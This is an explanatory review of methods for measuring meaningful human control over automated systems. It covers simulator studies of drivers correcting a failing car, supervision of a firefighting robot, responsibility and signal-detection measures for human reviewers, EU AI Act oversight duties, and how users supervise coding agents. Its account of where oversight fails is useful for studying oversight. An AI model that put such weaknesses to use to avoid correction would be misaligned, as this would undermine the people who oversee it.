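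Santoni de Sio and colleagues likewise use the proximity scale only for tracking and leave tracing to the evaluation cascade. An evaluator should keep the two results separate, because a good tracking score can't make up for a driver who can't step in. If the car misjudges the gap halfway through overtaking, the cyclist's safety may depend on how quickly the driver notices, which none of these weights or scores measures.

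## A simulator study that joins behaviour, ratings and comments

Researchers at Delft also had 24 people use a driving simulator in which the automated car repeatedly steered towards a motorcycle while overtaking (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*). They recorded how each person steered, collected ratings after every drive, and finally asked what had made people feel more or less in control. The Tesla interviews contained only drivers' own accounts, but here the researchers could compare how in control drivers felt with what they had done.

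### Four properties behind the questions

The questions came from four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for systems under meaningful human control:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", and the AI stays within it.
2. The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
3. A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
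4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system can work, such as dry motorways. The moral version adds the situations in which it ought to work. People can injure someone with a hammer, but they ought to use it only on nails. The third property is meant to keep people out of the moral crumple zone.

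Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the properties by brainstorming ways to satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions and grouping their ideas. The properties are more concrete than the conditions, but an evaluator still has to decide what to measure for each property.

### Supervising a firefighting robot

George and colleagues modelled their approach on a proposal for firefighting robots. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) reports a discussion among five experts on how to measure control over a robot that searches burning buildings. The robot makes routine decisions itself and passes its operator the morally sensitive ones, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a victim. It may misjudge a situation, so the operator also has to notice when it has kept a decision it should have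 passed on.

Verhagen and colleagues suggested scoring the operator's hit rate, the share of these mistakes that the operator corrects. Two of the experts thought needless interventions mattered much less, which makes sense when a missed mistake could kill someone. But evaluators need to record needless interventions too, because an operator who took every decision away from the robot would have a perfect hit rate while getting no help from it. Needless interventions are similar to false alarms in signal detection theory.

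Verhagen and colleagues added interviews because the hit rate doesn't show why an operator missed something. A designer should reduce the robot's messages if they overloaded the operator, but more training might help if the operator was too inexperienced to recognise a sensitive decision.

The group then ran an experiment with 72 people, reported in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025). Participants supervised two versions of the robot in a simple computer game. The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, using facts such as the temperature and the number of victims. One version passed decisions above 3.5 to the participant, while the more autonomous one passed only those above 5. Participants could also take over a decision from the robot or hand one back to it.

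Verhagen and colleagues measured five aspects of control and converted each to a score between 0 and 100 percent:

- operational control, from seven ratings of matters such as time pressure;
- involvement, from SAGAT questions about the fire and the victims;
- understanding, from SAGAT questions about the robot;
- interaction, from the share of decisions that the participant handled correctly;
- responsibility, from two ratings of how responsible the participant and the robot were.

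Each person's result was their lowest score among the five aspects. This score averaged 51 percent with the less autonomous robot and 47 percent with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. Understanding was the lowest-scoring aspect in 39 percent of cases, more often than any other.

The behaviour was more striking than the overall scores. The more autonomous robot kept some decisions that the researchers thought it should have passed to the participants, who took back only 27 percent of them on average. Nearly half of the participants noticed no difference between the robots, although one passed on 71 percent of its decisions and the other 19 percent.

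Some of these apparent misses may have been disagreements about where the dividing line should be. Verhagen and colleagues set the correct line at 4.2, the point at which people in an earlier survey became uncomfortable with a robot deciding. A participant who was still comfortable at 4.5 could reasonably have left the decision to the robot.

The overall scores are also probably too low, because each SAGAT score came from only eight questions per task. Suppose a participant would, in the long run, correctly answer 70 percent of the questions about the fire and 70 percent of those about the robot. The lower of the two eight-question scores would average only 61 percent, because the lowest-score rule uses whichever set happened to go worse. Adding three more aspects can only lower the result further.

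### Two ways to share a steering wheel

Overtaking requires continuous steering rather than a series of separate decisions. In the Delft simulator, each drive covered 1.4 kilometres of rural road and took about 103 seconds. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel, but could not brake or accelerate. The car kept to 50 kilometres per hour while other traffic travelled at 40, so participants repeatedly had to move into the oncoming lane to overtake.

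The automation followed a route the researchers had recorded in advance. In every automated drive, the route crossed the path of a motorcycle, and the car would hit it unless the driver intervened. The car gave no warning, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle. George and colleagues call this a silent failure.

The study compared two ways of combining the driver's steering with the automation's. In one, haptic shared control, both act on the wheel at once, and the driver feels the automation's steering as forces on the wheel. If the driver turns the wheel left with a torque (turning force) of 1 newton-metre and the automation turns it right with 0.6, the net torque is 0.4 newton-metres to the left. The driver can make gentle corrections all the time, but may have to push against the automation.

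In traded control, only the driver or the automation steers at any one time. When the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque to the steering wheel, the automation stopped steering completely. On a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, that threshold corresponds to a force of only 1 newton at the rim, about the weight of 100 grams. Once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually resumed steering.

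After four practice drives, each participant drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four times in each mode, in random order. After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Three covered compatible representations: whether the car understood the driver's intentions, whether the driver understood the car, and whether they worked towards the same goal. One covered whether the driver had sufficient control, and another whether the driver felt responsible. The other two covered safety and trust, which are not among the four properties. George and colleagues left out the first property because both modes had the same moral operational design domain.

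### What the steering data showed

The researchers also computed nine measures of behaviour from the simulator's records. The slope in this table is the average difference between traded and shared control, in standard deviations, and is positive when the measure was higher under traded control.

| Measure | How the researchers computed it | Prediction for shared control | Slope | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
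| Reaction time | Time from the start of the failure to the driver's first detectable response | Lower | 1.33 | <0.001 |
| Torque conflict | Product of the driver's and automation's torques when they opposed each other, averaged over the drive | Lower | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Maximum torque | The driver's strongest steering effort | Lower | 0.57 | <0.001 |
| Steering reversals | Changes of direction larger than 1 degree, per second | Lower | 0.00 | 0.99 |
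| Jerk | How abruptly the car's acceleration changed | Lower | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| Time to collision | The shortest time left before hitting the motorcycle during the failure | Higher | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Takeovers | Number per drive | Higher | −1.37 | <0.001 |
| Path deviation | Typical distance from the automation's route | Higher | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| Overtaking time | Total time in the oncoming lane | None | 0.46 | <0.001 |

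The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the modes had no real effect. George and colleagues counted p-values below 0.05 as significant, and by that threshold four of their eight predictions about the modes held. With shared control, drivers responded sooner, stayed further from a collision, took over more often and never had to steer as hard.

The two largest differences call for some caution because the researchers defined both measures differently in each mode. Under shared control, a response began when the driver's torque opposed the automation's, so a driver with a firm grip could be recorded as responding as soon as the car pulled against her, before she had noticed the motorcycle. Under traded control, a response began when the driver gained authority over the steering.

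The takeover count has a similar problem. Each new episode of conflict counted as a takeover under shared control, so a driver struggling against the wheel could record several in a few seconds. Under traded control, the automation withdrew after the first conflict and could not return for at least a second. The difference in time to collision is smaller but easier to interpret, because that measure was defined the same way in both modes.

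### Fifteen predictions about how drivers felt

George and colleagues also predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings. For each rating, they fitted a model of this form:

rating = driver's own baseline + effect of the mode + b₁ × measure₁ + … + b₉ × measure₉

The baseline accounts for people who rate everything highly. Each slope b shows how the rating changes with one measure when the other measures and the mode stay the same.

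The researchers confirmed only one of the 15 links. Drivers felt less understood by the car on drives with more torque conflict (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). They describe standardising the behavioural measures but not the ratings, so an increase of one standard deviation in conflict presumably lowered the rating by about a third of a point on a ten-point scale, which is a modest effect.

A second link was significant, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Drivers who reacted later gave higher ratings for sufficient control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). The other 13 predicted links were not significant.

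If no links existed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54 percent chance of at least one significant result in 15 tests. A common correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0033. The link between conflict and feeling understood meets this stricter threshold, but the link between late reactions and felt control doesn't. This second link is a puzzle to investigate further and has not been established as a fact about drivers.

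A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no link, particularly with 24 participants. For several measures, including torque conflict, a slope had to be around 0.2 or more to reach significance. The measures also overlap. Under shared control, the researchers counted takeovers from episodes of conflict, so a model containing both may not separate their effects well.

George and colleagues then looked for links they had not predicted, both across the two modes together and within each mode. With nine measures and seven ratings, this added 174 tests to the original 15. About nine of these should be significant by chance, and the researchers describe 13. For example, drivers seemed to feel safer when the car moved more smoothly, and under shared control more conflict went with a stronger sense of control. One result may contain an error, because the researchers describe the link between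 time to collision and feeling understood under traded control as positive but give a negative slope.

Drivers also rated shared control higher for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. George and colleagues had made no predictions about these differences and treat them as exploratory too. The modes did not differ clearly in how responsible the drivers felt or how well they thought the car understood them.

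### A struggle over the wheel, in three kinds of evidence

The confirmed link is an example of what the comments add. Suppose a driver wants to stay in the oncoming lane for another second, but the automation begins to steer back. She applies a torque of 0.5 newton-metres to the left while the automation applies 0.8 to the right. The conflict is the product of the two torques, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If this happens often during a drive, the average conflict rises, and she will probably rate the car lower on how well it understood her.

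The steering record shows how hard the driver and the car pulled against each other, but not what the driver objected to. After all the drives, the researchers asked participants to describe situations in which they had and had not felt understood. One described strong resistance when the car tried to steer differently from them. Another said the car had moved back into its lane too early and could have caused a crash. Participants felt better understood when the wheel offered little resistance, when the car let go at once, or when it anticipated a manoeuvre correctly.

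A designer could respond to these complaints by reducing the forces on the wheel or by improving the timing of manoeuvres. A designer who had only the telemetry and ratings would probably have thought only of reducing the forces. If the car pulls back towards its lane too early, gentler forces would make the mistake easier to correct but would not prevent it.

The automation in this experiment followed the same kind of fixed route whatever the driver wanted. George and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood. Such tuning is useful for comfort, but a manufacturer could also use it to raise the rating without making the car respond to anyone's reasons, so the rating is poor evidence of tracking.

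Low conflict isn't always good either. If the car steers towards a motorcycle and the driver lets it, there is no conflict, even though the driver should have resisted. Future experiments should report conflict during the failure separately from conflict during ordinary driving, where it more plausibly indicates a badly designed system.

The comments came only after the last drive, so nobody could match an explanation to a particular struggle over the wheel. They were coded more carefully than the Tesla interviews. Two people coded them, agreed on 38 of 57 items (67 percent), and settled the rest by discussion. Cohen's kappa was −0.20, slightly worse than chance, because each coder marked most factors as present and chance would have produced 72 percent agreement. The researchers preferred Gwet's AC1, which is better suited to such lopsided data and came to 0.54. The comments are a good source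 of explanations, but the first coding was too inconsistent to support precise counts.

### When a driver reacts late but feels in control

George and colleagues consider two explanations for the link between reacting late and feeling in control. Drivers who felt in control may have relaxed and therefore reacted late. Or a late reaction may have required a larger correction and so given the driver a stronger sense of having done something.

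They doubt the first explanation, complacency, because shared control had higher ratings for control and faster reactions. But the model already accounts for the difference between modes. Confident drivers could react later within each mode, even if one mode produces faster reactions and more confidence overall. The comparison between modes doesn't rule out complacency, especially since reaction time was defined in two ways.

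A third possibility is that some drivers saw the motorcycle early, chose to wait, and were right to feel in control. Time to collision might identify them, because a deliberate delay should leave a reasonable margin. In general, though, ratings of control were not clearly related to time to collision, at least among drivers whose other measures were similar. A rough calculation from the published p-value puts the slope between −0.10 and 0.16, so a strong link is unlikely.

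A driver might rate her control at 9 out of 10 but respond too late to avoid the motorcycle. An evaluator should judge her ability to supervise the car by what she did. Her rating is still informative, because someone who feels in control is unlikely to ask for training or watch the road more carefully. The evaluator then has to find out why she was late. If she hadn't seen the motorcycle, the display or her attention needs to improve. If she saw it and expected the car to avoid it, as many drivers in the Volvo experiment did, she has misunderstood the car.

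Asking her straight after the drive would help. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) recommend showing people critical moments from a task, for instance on video, and asking what was going on. Pausing a few of the drives at the start of the failure to ask SAGAT questions would give better evidence of what drivers had noticed.

Several participants said that readjusting after an abrupt takeover reduced their sense of control. If a driver reports this but avoids every motorcycle, the disagreement runs the other way, and more training in noticing hazards would be of little use. The evaluator should instead look at how the car hands over the steering, because a driver who is still readjusting may be slow to deal with the next problem.

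### Felt control and actual control

Van den Bosch and colleagues distinguish the control people experience from the control they have. In their experiment, participants played a physician who worked with an AI system to decide which patients should receive scarce hospital beds in a pandemic. The system either gave advice, handled patients the participant assigned to it, or assessed every patient on its own after receiving instructions.

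The researchers measured subjective control (whether people felt in charge), normative control (whether decisions followed official guidelines) and moral control (whether decisions matched the person's own values). Participants felt more engaged, exercised more control and complied better with the guidelines when the system advised them or handled only some patients, so experience and behaviour agreed in this case. But Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that following the guidelines is weak evidence of control, because a system can comply by coincidence.

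The driving experiment avoids this particular weakness. The car would have hit the motorcycle without intervention, so a driver who avoided it changed the outcome. The number of collisions avoided would therefore directly measure actual control, at least over steering. The nine measures do not include this number, although time to collision comes close.

Drivers still had limited control because they could not brake, which many people would do if their car turned towards a motorcycle. One participant gave this as a reason for feeling less in control. Yet participants rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes. George and colleagues suggest that telling participants they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even if the system made it hard for them to act. A high responsibility rating therefore does not rule out the mismatch that the third property is meant to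 prevent.

George and colleagues state that feeling in control doesn't prove that the conditions for meaningful human control hold. Their ratings also cover only the driver, so they show whether that person feels responsible, but not whether an investigator could trace the car's actions to someone who understood it.

### Eight failures in a row

The researchers present their results as preliminary evidence for a method. That caution is justified, because the participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community at Delft, and many had little experience of automated cars. Older drivers, or owners who have used such a system for years, might react differently. Participants may also have taken chances that they would avoid on a road, because they faced no risk of injury in the simulator.

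The two control modes were deliberately simple. The automation did not adapt its route to the driver, and traded control had no sounds or takeover requests. The results therefore don't show that shared control is generally better than traded control. A clear warning might have removed much of the difference in reaction time.

George and colleagues do not mention that participants could have learned to expect a failure, which may matter more than the limitations they do list. They told participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it then failed in all eight automated drives. Each drive contained two motorcycles, one of which was the target. By the fifth or sixth drive, an observant participant could have worked out that one of the two would be a problem, even though the researchers varied the target's position to prevent learning.

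Unlike the drivers in the Volvo experiment, participants faced a failure about every two minutes of driving, so their reactions probably show how well people respond when they are expecting a failure. The repeated failures may also have lowered trust in both modes and made participants feel more responsible. One participant said that distrust of an unfamiliar system had strengthened their sense of responsibility.

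Repeating the failure was practical because 24 people could provide 192 automated drives. With only one unexpected failure per person, the researchers would have needed 192 participants to get the same number. A compromise would be to give each person many uneventful drives and only one or two failures. The researchers could then compare the first failure, which nobody would expect, with the second.

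George and colleagues suggest that organisations could use the method to assess drivers and remote operators. They warn that the automation in such a test must support human control, because otherwise the test would mainly measure how well people cope with a bad design. The ratings would be less useful in a licensing test than in research, because a candidate who wants a licence has a strong incentive to report feeling responsible and in control. An examiner could still ask why the candidate reacted late, but would have to base the pass mark on behaviour.

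## People who supervise AI decisions and software agents

Someone who checks an AI's decisions, such as a loan officer or a radiologist, may leave only a series of yes-or-no answers, whereas the drivers in the simulator left a continuous record of their steering. An evaluator can use those answers to estimate how much the person influenced the outcomes and how well they told good decisions from bad ones, and the two estimates can differ widely.

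### Responsibility as leftover uncertainty

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a measure of a person's influence on outcomes. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties someone has been given, from causal responsibility, what the person actually contributes to the outcome. If a hospital makes a doctor answerable for every diagnosis but she always confirms what the software suggests, she has full role responsibility and almost no causal responsibility.

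The ResQu model covers only causal responsibility. Suppose an observer knows everything the automation detected, concluded and recommended. If the observer can then predict the outcome perfectly, the person added nothing. Any uncertainty that remains must come from the person, and the model expresses it as a share of the original uncertainty:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and Y stands for everything the automation contributed. H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

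H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × log₂ p(z)

The sum is over the possible outcomes z, each with probability p(z). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome once Y is known. A score of 0 means the automation fully determines the outcome, and a score of 1 means the outcome is independent of the automation.

Suppose loan software recommends approving half of all applications and refusing the other half. An officer makes the final decision and departs from the advice in 10 percent of cases of each kind. Approvals and refusals are still equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For an observer who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is:

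H(Z | Y) = −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47

The officer's score is therefore 0.47. If she departed from the advice in only 1 percent of cases, it would be 0.08.

The score measures how unpredictable a person makes the outcome, not the share of decisions she changes. This is why someone who changes a tenth of the decisions can get nearly half of the responsibility. An officer who always did the opposite of what the software advised would change every decision and score 0, because anyone who knew the advice could predict what he would do.

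Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that classifies targets and leaves the decision to engage to an operator. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has some independent information. Her responsibility depends largely on how well she and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as good at this, by the measure described below, her share of the responsibility drops below 20 percent, even though she makes the final decision on every engagement. In this model, which ignores time, her share is the same whether she must approve each engagement or can only stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a "human in the loop" can be misleading.

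The model also assumes that neither the person's behavior nor the machine's changes over time. Mackworth's radar research suggests that people's behavior may change when they keep watch for long periods.

### Influence without ability

The measure's main flaw is that it ignores whether the officer was right to depart from the advice. Suppose the loan software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong, half of them approvals and half refusals. One officer reverses exactly those 100, so every final decision is correct. Another reverses 100 at random, again split equally between approvals and refusals. Both officers score 0.47, but on average the second corrects only 10 mistakes and reverses 90 correct recommendations. That leaves 82 percent of his decisions correct, compared with 90 percent if he had accepted every recommendation.

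A low score is just as ambiguous. An officer who studies every application and agrees with excellent software scores 0, but so does one who approves the software's advice without reading it.

The theoretical version avoids much of this problem because it assumes a rational operator, who departs from the advice only when her own evidence justifies it. An evaluator who calculates the score from people's actual decisions can't be sure that they did the same.

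In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and judged from its length whether it was a defective item or an intact one. Defective items tended to be longer, but the two groups overlapped, so nobody could be certain. An automated aid showed its own classification with a red or green light. Half of the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one, and everyone did 100 trials with a good aid and 100 with a poor one.

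The researchers described both students and aids by their sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), the distance in standard deviations between the two groups of items as the observer perceives them. An observer with a d′ of 0 can only guess. An unbiased observer makes about 31 mistakes in 100 at a d′ of 1, and about 13 at 2.3.

| Student's sensitivity | Aid's sensitivity | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
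|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions assume that students make the best possible use of the aid. The predictions were close in two cases and somewhat low in a third, but students who had the hard task and the good aid took on nearly four times as much responsibility as they should have. They overrated their own judgement and gave the light too little weight. Their sensitivity with the aid's help was 2.0, lower than the aid's own 2.3. With an unbiased threshold, they would make about 16 mistakes in 100 and the aid alone about 13, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light. Treating their measured score of 46 percent as a sign of meaningful control would mean counting this error in their favour.

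In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two aids of equal sensitivity. One was neutral, while the other flagged items on slight evidence, catching 99.6 percent of defects but also flagging 65 percent of intact items. Measured responsibility was 43 percent with the neutral aid and 85 percent with the other. The students were no better at the task with the second aid, but they had more reason to disregard it.

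The students' sense of responsibility broadly followed their influence, with a correlation of 0.94 between felt and measured responsibility across the six group averages from both experiments. Because this figure is based on averages, it doesn't show that one student's feeling is a reliable guide to that student's influence. Felt responsibility also depended more on how good students thought the aid was than on what they had contributed. The ratings are weak evidence about tracing because the questions were about reliance, such as whether the student could have done as well without the aid. A student might have relied on the aid for everything and still accepted the blame for a defective item.

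### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

To measure ability, the evaluator has to know which of the AI's outputs were wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating the AI's errors as the signal that a human reviewer has to detect. A hit is then a wrong output that the reviewer flags, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer flags. Sensitivity combines the two rates:

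d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The same two rates also give the reviewer's threshold, or response bias:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag anything.

Three made-up reviewers each check 1,000 of the loan software's decisions, 100 of which are wrong. Each reviewer reverses as many approvals as refusals, which keeps their ResQu scores comparable.

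| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions reversed (of 100) | 80 | 50 | 17 |
| Correct decisions reversed (of 900) | 90 | 18 | 153 |
| Share of all decisions reversed | 17% | 6.8% | 17% |
| ResQu score | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 110 | 68 | 236 |

A and C reverse the same number of decisions and have the same influence, but C can't tell a good decision from a bad one. A and B are about equally able, although A reverses two and a half times as many decisions because A needs less evidence before objecting. A manager could ask B to object more readily, but asking C to object more or less readily would not help.

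Good sensitivity doesn't guarantee a good result. A leaves 110 wrong decisions, more than the 100 the software made alone. If all mistakes cost the same, the bank should prefer B. But if an uncorrected mistake costs ten times as much as a spoiled decision, A's mistakes cost as much as 290 spoiled decisions and B's as much as 518, so A is the better reviewer. The evaluator can measure the threshold, but someone else has to decide where it should be.

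*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person also leaves good outputs alone, often enough that the person and the AI together outperform either one separately. Reviewer A is good at error detection but, if all mistakes count equally, does not achieve synergy. This seems to be common, since according to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, people working with AI rarely get better results than the AI alone. A bank might still want reviewers to catch the few mistakes that would ruin someone, in which case overall accuracy is the wrong test.

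Researchers don't always choose the same signal, so published hit rates can mean different things. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. By that definition, reviewer A has a hit rate of 90 percent instead of 80. The sensitivity stays the same, but the sign of the threshold reverses. The study also counts only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the AI's, so its rates describe how people settle disagreements and exclude mistakes that the person and the AI both made.

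The way an AI presents its output can also move a person's threshold, meaning how much evidence they consider sufficient. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people examine possible answers. Recommendations moved the threshold, while the second approach left it close to where it was without AI. Total accuracy can hide this change, because a person who makes fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other may get the same score.

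Detecting unfairness is harder to score because the evaluator first has to choose a standard. Suppose recruitment software ranks two equally qualified candidates differently because one took a career break for childcare. A reviewer who objects scores a hit if the standard forbids penalising such breaks, but a false alarm if it allows employers to reward unbroken experience. Langer and colleagues argue that signal detection still works once the standard is explicit.

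Sample size is a more practical problem. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 wrong decisions, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. Planting more errors would narrow that range, but a reviewer who constantly sees mistakes may become more suspicious than she would be at work, as the Delft drivers probably did after several motorcycles.

A reviewer may also have to notice when a system becomes less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with aids that lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points of reliability without warning. A fall from 90 to 85 percent raises the expected number of errors in 100 decisions from 10 to 15. Even a person who counted every error would struggle to be sure of the decline, because an aid that stayed at 90 percent would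 still make 15 or more errors in 100 decisions about 7 percent of the time. For small declines, a company would do better to analyse its records than to blame a reviewer for missing them.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sensitivity describes what a reviewer can detect, but a reviewer who detects everything may lack the power or the will to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions that the person has to meet:

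- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, gives only the appearance of power.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind on it.
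- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Under this definition, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. Sterz and colleagues say that the first three are together enough for moral responsibility, so their definition amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They do not list competence as a separate condition because it only makes a person more likely to have the knowledge and control already required.

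Their examples of missing intentions are useful because the earlier measures hardly cover intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions could have complete power and excellent knowledge, and use both to reverse high rankings for applicants of colour. In a more ordinary case, a manager must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the strongest candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper. Accountability can also help or hinder oversight. Someone who has to explain her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she has to file a report after every override, she may let a doubtful output pass.

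An officer who can reverse any loan decision but rightly agrees with all of them has full causal power and a ResQu score of 0, so the score doesn't measure causal power. An evaluator can test causal power by having the officer object to a decision and checking whether the outcome changes. Sensitivity is reasonable evidence of epistemic access. The evaluator could test self-control by comparing sensitivity at the beginning and end of a long shift. Assessing intentions probably requires interviews, a look at what the organisation rewards, and a check on whether false alarms fall mainly on one group of people.

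Sterz and colleagues treat each condition as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given context. They also assess the overseer, whereas Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A company may have a year without harm because its AI performed well, even if the overseer paid no attention, and harm can occur through bad luck under a capable overseer. An evaluator therefore needs evidence about the overseer as well as the record of harm, particularly when serious harm is rare.

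### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

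As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

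For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Most of this corresponds to Sterz's first two conditions: causal power (authority and the ability to stop the system) and epistemic access (understanding and interpretation). Awareness of over-reliance is relevant to self-control, though a person can know about the tendency and still give in to it. Neither article explicitly addresses the overseer's intentions.

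The Act sets no examination or minimum hit rate for any of these requirements, and the word "necessary" makes the standard depend on the circumstances. That flexibility is sensible for a law that covers both exam marking and medical devices. But a deployer could present a training certificate as proof of competence, although a certificate doesn't show how well the person can tell wrong decisions from correct ones or whether anyone acts on their objections. Regulators could reasonably ask for the results of a test with planted errors, including how many false alarms the person raised.

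These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A coding agent is not usually a high-risk system, so the duties would still not cover most people who supervise one.

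### From single decisions to chains of actions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual models of oversight were designed for a classifier whose output goes to a person. A loan officer, for example, receives one recommendation at a time, whereas a coding agent may read files, edit them, run tests and install software in a sequence that nobody planned. Someone who monitors an agent needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from a merely unusual one, because deleting 400 files may be exactly what the user asked for.

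The ResQu score also fails for the many coding agents that ask the user for permission before a risky step. The agent always recommends going ahead, so if the evaluator records only that recommendation, Y never varies and H(Z | Y) equals H(Z). A user who refuses one request in a thousand then scores a perfect 1, and for a user who approves everything, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. To make the score meaningful, the evaluator would have to record more of what the agent knew, such as the type of command and the files involved.

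Signal detection is easier to adapt, but the evaluator has to define what counts as an error and how soon the user must catch it. If the agent sends a customer's data to the wrong address at step 12 and the user notices at step 15, the user has recognized the problem too late to prevent it. That should normally count as a miss when measuring supervision.

### How often people approve and interrupt

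Laboratories have published some large-scale evidence on what users do. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission requests. Anthropic was introducing a feature that lets a classifier make many of these decisions, and it cited the figure in arguing that people stop paying close attention to the prompts.

Users may be approving requests carelessly, but a high approval rate doesn't show it. Suppose 1,000 requests include 10 dangerous ones. A careful user might refuse all 10, along with 60 others that she considers unnecessary. A careless user might refuse 70 at random, which on average would stop fewer than one of the dangerous requests. Both users would approve 93 percent. And if nearly all the requests are harmless, good judgement would produce a high approval rate.

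Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with automatic approval of every action in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

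Anthropic's explanation is that users change their method as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This fits both figures and is more plausible than carelessness, which would not explain the rise in interruptions. But the figures could also arise because experienced users give the agent harder work that goes wrong more often, or because people who had bad results gave up long before their 750th session. Users also interrupt for reasons unrelated to error, such as when the agent is slow or has already done enough.

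The 9 percent interruption rate doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes users caught. If the agent made a serious mistake in 9 percent of turns and users interrupted exactly those turns, they would have caught every one. If it made serious mistakes in 30 percent of turns, users would have missed at least 70 percent of the bad turns.

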